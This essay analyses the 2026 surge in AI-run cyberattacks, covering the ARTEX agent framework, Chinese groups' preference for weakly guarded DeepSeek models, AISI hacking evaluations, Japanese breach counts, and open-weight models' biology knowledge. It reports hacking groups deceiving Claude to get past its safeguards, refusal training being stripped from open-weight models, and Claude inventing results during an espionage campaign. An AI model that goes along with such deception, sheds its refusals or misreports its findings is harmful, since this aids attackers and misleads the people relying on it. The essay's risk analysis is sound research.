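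CrowdStrike had followed Vapor Panda since 2021 and had not previously seen it use AI, so we can compare the group before and after it adopted AI. Its list of targets grew, but we can't tell by how much without a count of its earlier targets. We also can't tell whether the list grew because of AI or because the group's superiors asked for more.

*AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes research by the security company Kaspersky on a smaller campaign, in which attackers used CyberStrikeAI against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand, looked around for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they had installed the agent, they controlled the network's main administrator accounts within three to four days. Comparing the speed of the two stages somewhat favors the agent, because it started with the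 access the attackers had already gained by hand.

The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. That would matter a great deal for predictions about lone attackers and small groups. But the best-documented campaigns are poor evidence for the claim, because experienced espionage groups ran them. Vapor Panda's operator chose the targets, stepped in at decision points and gave the agents useful material from earlier leaks. These cases show AI making skilled people faster, which is different from turning a beginner into a competent hacker.

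### Old weaknesses, found faster

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a November 24 post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the clearest official account of what AI added. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's findings that attackers had exploited no new weaknesses and that the frameworks gave a typical attacker no new capability. Attackers gained speed, persistence and low cost. An agent searches exhaustively, learns from a failure immediately and can run around the clock.

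In one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, for example, the operator gave the agent a set of authentication keys that had leaked from a Greek government body in 2022. The keys still worked, probably because nobody had changed them since. Any competent attacker who had the keys could have used them, but the agents could follow up many such leads at once.

CISA agrees that the frameworks increase the speed and scale of attacks but don't change attackers' techniques. The NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. It also finds the frameworks noisy and therefore easy to detect, though it warns that future ones may be stealthier. Microsoft recorded more than 111,000 failed log-ons on October 11 alone (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*).

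AI could have made a substantial difference even if it gave attackers no new capability. Many organisations had unknowingly relied on attackers not having time to find their forgotten passwords and unpatched servers, and an attacker who can check everything removes that protection.

### Why attackers chose DeepSeek

ARTEX works with Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, and open-weight models. The FBI examined ARTEX installations that attackers controlled and found that Chinese models were the most common, with DeepSeek's Flash family dominant. It attributed this to the models' good balance of capabilities, relatively low cost, and "lack of observable guardrails" for work that looks like penetration testing.

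Researchers at the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 had reached much the same conclusion in August, before the surge. BigGo ファイナンス's *中国系国家ハッカー、DeepSeek AI活用で攻撃量が倍増＝研究者* (2026) reports their view that Chinese state hackers preferred DeepSeek because it performed well, cost little to run and had relatively weak restrictions on cybersecurity work. The same hackers also used ChatGPT and Claude Code when they found them useful.

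It is hard to say how much the guardrails mattered, because the other two reasons also favor a Chinese model. In AISI's simulated network attack, a long run with Claude cost about 71 times as much as one with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a difference that attackers who run agents around the clock will notice. In one intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents took in roughly 1.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process and providers charge for. Each extra dollar per million tokens would have added about $1,400 to the bill, before any discounts. Chinese-speaking groups may also prefer a Chinese model because they know it, and because Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in China.

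Suppose DeepSeek's dominance was 90% likely if attackers cared about guardrails as well as price, and 60% likely if they cared only about price and convenience. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which modestly supports the claim that safeguards affect behaviour. The FBI's explanation adds some weight, but the FBI could more easily observe which models the attackers used than why they used them, unless the attackers discussed their reasons in the recovered records.

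However, between May and August, four hacking groups got around Claude's safeguards and ran attacks mostly with versions of it, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026). Attackers could evidently use a well-guarded hosted model, at least until its provider noticed.

Both findings make sense if safeguards make misuse harder but not impossible. Some attackers will put in the extra effort to use a better model, and others will switch to a different one. In that case, safeguards on Claude may have moved misuse to DeepSeek without preventing much of it. How much harm they prevent depends on how much worse the substitute is at the task, and a cheap model was apparently good enough for exploiting old weaknesses in badly defended networks.

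Attacks made through stolen accounts could help show whether attackers choose models for their low price or their weak guardrails. These attackers don't pay for the model, so if they still avoid the best-guarded ones, price can't be the reason.

### Downloaded weights or a hosted service

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and also sells access to the models on its own servers. Other companies host them too. An attacker who "used DeepSeek" might therefore have run a private copy that nobody could monitor, or sent requests to a company that could have read them and closed the account.

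Nobody seems to have established publicly which of these the ARTEX attackers did. Vehent emphasises private copies and warns that closing accounts no longer stops attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines. That is true, but it doesn't show that these attackers ran private copies.

Several details suggest that at least some of the activity used hosted models. CrowdStrike refers to "DeepSeek and another commercial LLM", which suggests that it regarded DeepSeek as a commercial service too. The second model ran on a subscription, so Vapor Panda was willing to let at least one provider see its requests. Amazon found other ARTEX users accessing models with stolen keys, which they wouldn't need if they ran the models themselves. The NCSC attributes attackers' low costs to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", so it seems to think that attackers use both self-run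 and hosted models.

The volume of data is consistent with either running the model on rented servers or using DeepSeek's hosted service. If Vapor Panda's 1.4 billion tokens were spread over all 11 days, its agents took in about 1,500 tokens a second, which a powerful rented server could handle. The whole operation used far more, but a state-backed group could afford several servers. Hosted access still looks somewhat more likely for much of the activity, because it would have been less trouble and a group that left its agents' transcripts exposed on a server probably wasn't being very careful about secrecy, though this is a guess from indirect evidence.

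If the attackers used the hosted service, DeepSeek could have refused requests, looked for suspicious patterns and banned accounts, as Anthropic does. The case would then show what attackers do when one major provider has much weaker safeguards than the others, but it would provide little evidence about the effect of releasing weights.

If the attackers ran private copies, the case is a test of open weights, and stricter rules for providers would not have stopped them. Attackers may also combine the two, using the hosted service because it is easy and keeping the downloadable version as a backup.

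We would learn more if DeepSeek started banning ARTEX users. If attacks then fell for months, most attackers must have depended on the company's service. If attacks hardly fell, the attackers either already had private copies or could quickly switch to another host. DeepSeek and the companies that host its models could also answer much of the question now by checking their logs for the campaigns that CrowdStrike and Microsoft have described.

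### Why the surge came in autumn

DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, twenty months before the South Korean breaches. If attackers had needed only a capable model without strong safeguards, the surge should have come in 2025. The three main possible explanations for the later surge are better models, the new tool, and attackers' slowness to adopt AI.

R1 may not have been good enough. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation in which Claude did most of the work. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* treats this operation as a turning point. It shows that the best hosted models could already run much of an intrusion. If open-weight models were then four to seven months behind, as AISI later found for hacking skills, they reached that level between January and April 2026. This explains most of the delay between R1 and the surge,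 but leaves the last five to eight months unexplained.

Cost may account for some of those months, because agents that make thousands of attempts need a model that is cheap as well as capable. Vehent describes the models in the ARTEX campaigns as mid-tier, so frontier progress is only an indirect explanation. In December the NCSC published another post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, about the risk from the most advanced models, but the autumn attackers mostly did not use them.

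ARTEX itself fits the timing of the attacks best. Attackers started using it within a month or two of its release, and groups with no known connection to each other used it. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) describes a "new breed" of widely available tools that can breach a company's network in hours. *ARTEX and beyond* (Cisco Talos, 2026) says that such frameworks reduce the skill an attacker needs because they link the stages of an attack automatically. A model alone can answer questions about hacking, but someone has to build the software that lets it act, remember what it has learned and try another route when one fails.

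But HexStrike, a similar framework that CISA also names, was already public in 2025, and no attacks on this scale followed. This suggests that a framework also needs a sufficiently good model. Attacks were also rising before ARTEX could have had much effect. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) described an attacker directing operations with DeepSeek at the end of July. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that by late August, Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI.

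We would expect that earlier rise if attackers were adopting AI gradually. But they adopted ARTEX almost at once, so they are not slow to pick up a convenient tool. Building a tool that worked well and was easy to use was probably the slow part, and only a few people had to do that before everyone else could copy the tool.

Part of the surge may also reflect better detection. ARTEX is noisy, and careless users left their servers open to researchers. Once CrowdStrike described the tool, other companies knew what to look for. An attacker who used a private, home-made framework in 2025 might never have appeared in the record. Better detection is unlikely to explain the whole rise, since the South Korean institutions were disclosing breaches before CrowdStrike's first report, but it makes the rise look more sudden than it was.

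The most likely explanation is that cheap models became good enough for these attacks during the first half of 2026, and ARTEX then made the models easy to use. Weak safeguards also helped the attackers, but we don't know how much smaller the surge would have been if DeepSeek had guarded its service as tightly as Anthropic does. Some attackers would have given up, while others would have downloaded the weights or worked around another company's filters.

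Researchers could test most of this on a simulated network by running an open-weight model from early 2025 and one from autumn 2026, each with a 2025 framework and with ARTEX. If the old model with ARTEX did nearly as well as the new model with ARTEX, the tool was the main cause. If the new model did nearly as well with the old framework, the main cause was better models. If only the new model with ARTEX succeeded, neither would have been enough alone. Repeating the runs with strict safeguards on the new model would show how much those safeguards slow an attacker who already has a good tool.

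The delay also affects the timing test, which depends on attackers exploiting new capabilities quickly. Attackers took one or two months to start using ARTEX, a finished tool, and seem to have taken much longer to make full use of models released without such a tool. Even for computer crime, then, a few quiet months after a model's release may mean only that nobody has yet built convenient software around it.

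### Harms that need physical work

All four explanations predicted a rise in digital crime, so the ARTEX surge does little to separate them. It is better evidence of how AI helps when a crime has no physical step. The attackers made huge numbers of attempts that each took little effort, and accepted that most would fail.

This approach transfers badly to biology. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. Making 200 independent attempts gives an 87% chance of at least one success, while making four gives only a 4% chance. An agent can make 200 attempts on computer networks in days. A person growing cells has to wait for them, pay for new materials after each failure and avoid attracting attention throughout. AI may improve the chance that each attempt succeeds, but it can't make cells grow fast enough to allow hundreds of attempts in days.

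Feedback is also slower to interpret in biology, because an agent learns immediately that a password is wrong and can try something else, while the reason an experiment failed is often unclear. The surge in cyberattacks is therefore compatible with physical work being a major bottleneck for biological attacks. People who cite the surge as proof that biological attacks will soon follow overlook this work, which ARTEX did not have to do.

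The case does, however, weaken the argument that AI poses little biological danger because no catastrophe has happened yet. By March 2026, capable DeepSeek models had been free to download for fourteen months, and no wave of AI-run intrusions had followed. The wave arrived six months later. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) says that for most of the year such attacks had still been mainly laboratory demonstrations or single cases. Computer crime has far more willing offenders than bioterrorism and requires no laboratory work, yet the wave still took more than a year to arrive, so a similar quiet period in biology is weak evidence that the danger is small.

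A biological equivalent of ARTEX would have to take over physical steps as well as planning. The closest would be software that sent work to automated laboratories and corrected its own failed experiments. Those laboratories can inspect orders and refuse customers, a check that owners of badly defended computers don't have. Each round of experiments would still take weeks, so misuse of such a system would probably spread more slowly than ARTEX did.

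Computer attacks could also cause physical harm directly, through hospitals, power grids or water systems. The FBI lists energy and healthcare among the industries that ARTEX users have targeted, but no reported ARTEX attack has caused mass deaths. The attackers' known aims could explain this. Spies want a ministry's computers to keep working so they can keep reading its mail, and thieves want money or data they can sell. This gives some support to the low-demand explanation, since groups with privileged access to many organisations apparently used it to steal information. The support is limited because access to an organisation's email wouldn't give even a willing attacker the means to kill thousands of people.

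## Cyberattack counts and model capability, 2024 to 2026

Computer crime is the best test of the four explanations, because many people want to steal money or secrets and break-ins seldom involve physical work. If attacks stayed rare even though models could carry them out, low demand and physical bottlenecks would be poor explanations, leaving mainly safeguards and slow adoption by attackers.

Attackers also learn within seconds whether an attempt has worked, and attempts are frequent enough to measure changes in their rate. In April 2026, Japanese businesses reported about 5.5 cases of unauthorised access a day to the country's privacy regulator. At that rate there would be 88 reports in 16 days, and if reports were independent, chance would rarely add more than 28. A rise of a third would therefore be detectable in 16 days. If biological attacks happened once every ten years, a decade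 would be too short to tell whether the rate had doubled.

The best hosted models became much better at hacking in April 2026, but Japan's breach reports did not rise sharply until October. Much of the difficulty is explaining this six-month gap.

### What models could do, and when

AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. An apprentice here has roughly one to three years of cybersecurity experience.

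Those tasks test one skill at a time. AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. One range, The Last Ones, is a weakly defended company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts and also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten.

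AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on December 1, 2026. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

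| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary users could not have got the same results. The network had no security staff watching it, no cloud systems and no real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, but no passwords, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks.

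The jump from no solved runs to all of them exaggerates how much the models improved, because a modest gain at each step of a long attack can greatly raise the chance of completing it. If a route has 30 independent steps, a model that succeeds at each one 90% of the time finishes in 4% of runs, and one that succeeds 99% of the time finishes in 74%. The security company Irregular tested two of the same models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, which is still a big improvement for one generation. Neither model solved any challenges in the "Elite" category.

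### How far behind open-weight models are

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models trail hosted ones by four to seven months in hacking skills, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) gives a gap of only about three months for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it uses general benchmark scores, and a model can nearly catch up on general benchmarks while still being worse at long attacks.

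The estimate also depends on what counts as catching up. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested an earlier version, Kimi K3, soon after its release on July 16. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, a hundred days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If one completion counts as catching up, the gap was little more than three months. But Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. On a test of turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so on about half the tasks.

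Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. Its developer had planned to release the weights in late July, so by then attackers had access to an unguarded model that could sometimes take over a small, badly defended network.

### Attackers on hosted models

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used OpenAI's models for research, translation and help with code. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 added little to what the groups could do with public non-AI tools.

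By October 2024 OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations that year, and by October 2025 it had disrupted more than 40 since February 2024. Those totals imply about 20 in the first nine months and about 20 in the following year, so the pace did not increase while models became much better at hacking. But the totals include propaganda and scams, and they depend on what OpenAI chooses to investigate and publish. They also exclude anyone running an open-weight model privately. If attackers moved to such models, OpenAI could close fewer accounts even as attacks rose.

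Individual cases show more clearly how the use of hosted models changed. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025 it described the espionage campaign it had detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. They used it against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

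Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per hacking campaign. Claude also made things up, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that others could check, so that estimate rests on the company's own reading of its logs.

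The campaign is evidence that safeguards don't stop every capable attacker, because some break-ins succeeded even though Claude was among the better-guarded models. Anthropic noticed the campaign and banned the accounts within about ten days of starting its investigation. Safeguards didn't prevent the campaign but seem to have cut it short, which could still matter a lot if every new campaign needs new accounts and a new deception.

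### Official breach counts

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission provides unusually useful monthly figures in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* ("Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access", 2026).

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Leaks affecting more than a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
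| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

Reports per day rose by about 13% a month between April and September. Growth at that rate would have produced about 180 reports in the first 16 days of October, so it does not account for some 650 of the reports from those days. *Double Trouble* (2026), published by the Japanese site Nippon.com, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, but the regulator's table does not record whether an attacker used AI.

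Some of the 650 extra reports are probably duplicates. When a company hires a contractor to handle personal data, both may report the same break-in, so one break-in at a contractor with a hundred clients could produce a hundred reports. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) suggests this was a growing problem by early December. If each break-in produced 20 reports, 33 break-ins would account for all 650.

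The table also dates each case by when the regulator received the first report, which may be long after the intrusion. Companies that checked their systems after the news of the South Korean breaches and ARTEX could have found break-ins from the summer and reported them all in October. A fuller answer would require the regulator to publish the intrusion dates.

More thorough checking and more cautious reporting should mostly add small cases, because a company is less likely to overlook a leak affecting millions. But the daily rate of leaks affecting more than a million people rose about eightfold between September and October, compared with fivefold for all reports. This is moderate evidence that attacks themselves increased. The evidence would be stronger if we knew that the 22 large leaks came from 22 separate break-ins.

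The table undercounts breaches because it leaves out public bodies and industries that report to other ministries, such as finance and telecommunications. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 1,256 incidents for the year to March 2026, or 3.4 a day. The regulator received two thirds of that number in the first 16 days of October.

British officials described a similar change, though without monthly figures. On September 22, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, the NCSC's annual report still came with a caution that exploitation had not risen to match the number of newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the agency announced a "marked rise" in AI-assisted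 attacks since September. These statements are compatible if attackers were mostly using old weaknesses, as the NCSC found, rather than new ones.

### What the rise followed

The table below puts the two series side by side.

| Period | Best hosted models | Best open-weight models | Japanese reports per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | Claude does most of the work in an espionage campaign | Six to ten months behind for most of 2025 | 3.4 |
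| April to June 2026 | Mythos Preview finishes The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 averages 11 of 32 steps | 5.6 |
| July to September 2026 | At least four have finished The Last Ones | Kimi K3 finishes it once in ten attempts | 8.2 |
| October to November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra solves Zero Energy | Six to seven months behind | 51.9 (October 1–16) |

The timing test is whether harm rose while only hosted models were capable, or only after open-weight models caught up. If the hosted models of 2025 were enough to increase harm, reports should have risen by early 2026. They may have, since April's rate was 60% above the average for the previous year. But the number of breaches can grow this fast without much help from AI. In Britain, the NCSC counted 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, and that period ended before Anthropic detected the espionage campaign.

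Reports then rose steadily through the summer as better open-weight models came out, which fits the safeguard explanation. The rise also fits the not-yet explanation, because attackers could have been gradually learning to use hosted models that had improved in April.

Neither type of model explains the sudden jump in October very well. Suppose each attacker independently took six months on average to start using the capability that arrived in April. About 59% of them would have started by the middle of September and 64% by early October, so attacks would have risen by less than a tenth. A fivefold rise requires something that affected many attackers, or many reports, at about the same time, such as a convenient tool like ARTEX, a break-in at a large contractor, or a wave of companies checking their systems.

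The arrival of a tool is the best single explanation for the timing, because British and American agencies reported the same frameworks in attacks on their own countries, where a Japanese contractor or a change in Japanese reporting would have had no effect. But the tool's role does not settle whether safeguards were holding attackers back before it arrived. ARTEX made existing models more useful, as the not-yet explanation predicts, and most of its users connected it to weakly guarded models, as the safeguard explanation predicts.

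The test becomes less informative each year as the lag of open-weight models shortens. If attacks follow a capable model after six months on average, and there would be a 95% chance of a quiet interval if safeguards were working, then a quiet interval of ten months would favour the safeguards explanation over the not-yet explanation by 5 to 1. The ratio would be 2.8 to 1 for six and a half months and 1.6 to 1 for three months.

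Defenders use hosted models too, so if attacks stay low after a capable one comes out, the reason may be that defenders used it to fix their systems first. A quiet interval produced by patching would then appear to support the safeguard explanation. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said large companies now fix hundreds of flaws in one update and the developers of the Linux kernel had patched more than a thousand in a month. Patches can also help attackers, who can study them to find flaws in systems that have not installed them.

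It isn't clear whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. In its annual report, the NCSC expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they control the systems under attack. But Dave Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, had argued in September that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow because attackers can use AI more freely. Both could be right if well-run organisations become safer while neglected ones become easier to attack.

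A better test may come in 2027. The NCSC expects open-weight models to roughly match today's best hosted models that year, and AISI's figure of a four-to-seven-month lag would put an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June. Researchers could count break-ins at well-defended organisations, which the cheap models of autumn 2026 were poorly suited to attack. If these break-ins stay rare until an open-weight model can solve Zero Energy and then become more common, the safeguard explanation will gain support. An earlier increase would favour the not-yet explanation, provided investigators could show that the attackers had not stolen access to a model or bought it from a reseller.

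### Critical infrastructure and the refrigerator attacks

So far these figures are mostly about stolen data. Attacks on power, water, transport or hospitals could do physical harm, and the NCSC published its forecast for them in November. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes its main judgements. The NCSC considers it "likely" that by 2028 attackers will use AI against known flaws in the older technology that runs critical infrastructure, and "highly likely" that by then someone will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British infrastructure. In British intelligence assessments, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 75%, and "highly likely" 80% to 90%.

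The NCSC assigns these high probabilities to fairly modest events. One ransomware attack on a water company's billing computers would fulfil the second forecast without interrupting anyone's water supply. The NCSC does not give a probability of mass casualties in these judgements.

On November 2, attackers disrupted refrigeration systems in at least seven European countries, and some shops had to throw food away, according to Xinhua's *EU says supermarket cyberattacks not isolated, investigations ongoing* (2026). At first sight, this looks like an early case of physical harm. *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (Zorz, 2026) reported that similar attacks had hit freezers in French supermarkets three weeks earlier.

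No public evidence shows that the attackers used AI, and the European Commission said it was too early to name anyone responsible. Euronews' *Why are supermarket freezers being hacked across Europe?* (2026) raises the possibility that AI could make future attacks worse. Euronews' *Hackers probed Europe's fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026) blames basic security weaknesses. Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, noted that some 10,300 refrigeration systems worldwide were reachable from the internet. Attackers could have found and disrupted badly protected systems without AI, so the attacks are about as likely with it as without it. They show that a computer attack can spoil food in several countries at once, but they aren't evidence for or against AI misuse until investigators publish more.

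### The distance to a catastrophe

Two published thresholds help define a catastrophe in computer crime. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets it much higher, at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The warnings about AI misuse concerned harm on the larger scale, so OpenAI's threshold is the fairer test of whether they have come true.

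Cyberattacks by criminals and states caused billions of dollars in damage before AI could help much. The 2017 NotPetya attack spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and cost about $10 billion, by an American government estimate. That is ten times California's figure of $1 billion, but a twentieth of $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" could mean.

The autumn 2026 attacks also appear to be well below OpenAI's threshold. Japan's leaks since April affected a cumulative 260 million people, many counted more than once. If each leaked record cost $10 in notifications, fraud and repairs, which is only a guess, the total would be $2.6 billion, or about 1% of $200 billion. That total would also be spread over more than 2,000 reports, many of them unrelated to AI.

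The gap is even wider for deaths, since no public report links an AI-run intrusion to a death. Ordinary ransomware has contributed to at least one. After a 2024 attack on a London pathology service, King's College Hospital found that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death. To kill thousands this way, attackers would have to disable many hospitals, or a large region's power or water, and prevent engineers from quickly restoring them. Zero Energy did not test anything like that, and AISI says its results do not show whether a model could cause harm in a live network.

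Better models may not make many more people want to cause mass deaths. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase the speed and scale of their attacks. This favours low demand as the explanation for the absence of mass deaths. But deaths could rise with the number of attacks even if nobody's motives change, because a criminal who shuts down a hospital's computers to collect a ransom can kill patients without wanting to.

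## Open-weight models and the absence of AI-enabled biological attacks

Computer criminals adopted weakly guarded models in large numbers once ARTEX made them easy to use. Nothing similar has happened in biology, and some people conclude that safeguards have little to do with it. Their argument has three premises:

1. Anyone can download a model that knows as much practical biology as the hosted models that developers guard most closely.
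2. Anyone can remove that model's refusals, and no company can see what they do with it afterwards.
3. Nobody knows of an AI-enabled biological attack.

So safeguards can't be what prevents one.

The first premise became roughly true sometime between August 2025 and April 2026. The second is true for people with some technical skill. The third is true as far as the public record shows, and the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, still treats such an attack as a future event. But the premises support the conclusion only weakly, because most people who have quantified the danger expect successful attacks to be very rare.

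### What open-weight models know about biology

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives biology scores for 13 open-weight models, including the company's own model, Beam. Reflection AI used four tests from SecureBio. In three of them, each question presents four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. The fourth asks for written answers to questions that very few specialists can answer.

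The table compares these scores with those of GPT-5.5, a hosted model that SecureBio tested in April 2026 with its biology filter switched off.

| Test | Human experts (approximate) | Best open-weight model | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | GPT-5.5 (hosted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 21% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| Work with human pathogens | 31% | 61.0% (Beam) | 60.0% | 64.7% |
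| Molecular biology | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 59.3% | 56.2% |
| Advanced biology | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 47.9% | 53.2% |

The virology row isn't a fair comparison, because the open-weight models answered only text questions from a newer version of the test, while GPT-5.5 also had to interpret images. In the other rows, the best open-weight models of late 2026 scored within about five points of GPT-5.5, ahead on one test and behind on two.

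All 13 models scored above the expert figure on human pathogens, and the lowest score was 48.3%. One of the 13 was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so a model that outscores most experts on this test has been free to download since August 2025.

The 2025 laboratory trial showed that a model with high scores may not help a beginner much. Reflection AI also ran a planning trial, in which 20 people with no scientific education each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total.

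The trial is too weak to support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. No participants worked without AI, so the trial could not measure uplift, and two non-zero scores out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Beam's lower scores may also partly reflect refusals, which an attacker could remove, and the company's description of the trial doesn't mention disabling them.

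### When open-weight models caught up

In mid-2025, developers began to judge strong safeguards necessary, first for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and then for OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind also thought revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach the company's own threshold within months. All three companies described what a model might be able to do, so they never set a precise level of capability for open-weight models to match.

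The best evidence for 2025 comes from OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the model to be as capable as possible in biology. They assumed an attacker with expert knowledge of AI and millions of dollars to spend on computing.

Even this version scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, and only one point above it on the fourth. OpenAI had rated ChatGPT Agent at its "High" level and o3 below it. On SecureBio's tests, this version scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's R1-0528. Open-weight models were therefore close to o3 in August 2025, but probably behind ChatGPT Agent.

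By April 2026, open-weight models had probably caught up with the guarded models of the previous summer. CAISI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro that month and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier in general ability. That puts it roughly level with the best models of August 2025, by which time both Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent had been released. CAISI's estimate does not cover biology specifically, but V4 Pro scored 52% on the virology test, tying with Beam for third place among the 13 models.

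People have therefore had open-weight equivalents of the guarded models of mid-2025 for between 8 and 16 months. The period is shorter if the danger began with a later generation. Kimi K3, which is roughly comparable to GPT-5.5 on these tests, has been downloadable only since late July.

"Equivalent" here means equivalent on tests. Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 also drew on trials in which people wrote plans with the model's help, and nobody seems to have published the same trials with an open-weight model.

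### Removing refusals and running the model

Training a model to refuse doesn't erase its knowledge. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an introduction for policymakers, describes refusal training as a thin behavioural layer on top of that knowledge. Further training can remove the layer. Wallace and colleagues' version refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities.

Many open-weight models refuse few high-risk biology requests to begin with. SecureBio has a set of 398 such requests that it thinks a model should refuse. In Reflection AI's tests, Muse Glimmer refused 77% of them, Beam 65% and gpt-oss-120b 61%. The other ten models each refused 36% or less.

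Running the strongest models is harder than downloading them. According to Forkast, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.56 terabytes, nearly fifty times the memory of a home computer with 32 gigabytes. At the same compression, Beam would need about 280 gigabytes and gpt-oss-120b about 67. Someone who wants to use Kimi K3 privately has to rent powerful servers and know how to set them up. Otherwise, they have to use a company that hosts the model, and that company could monitor their requests.

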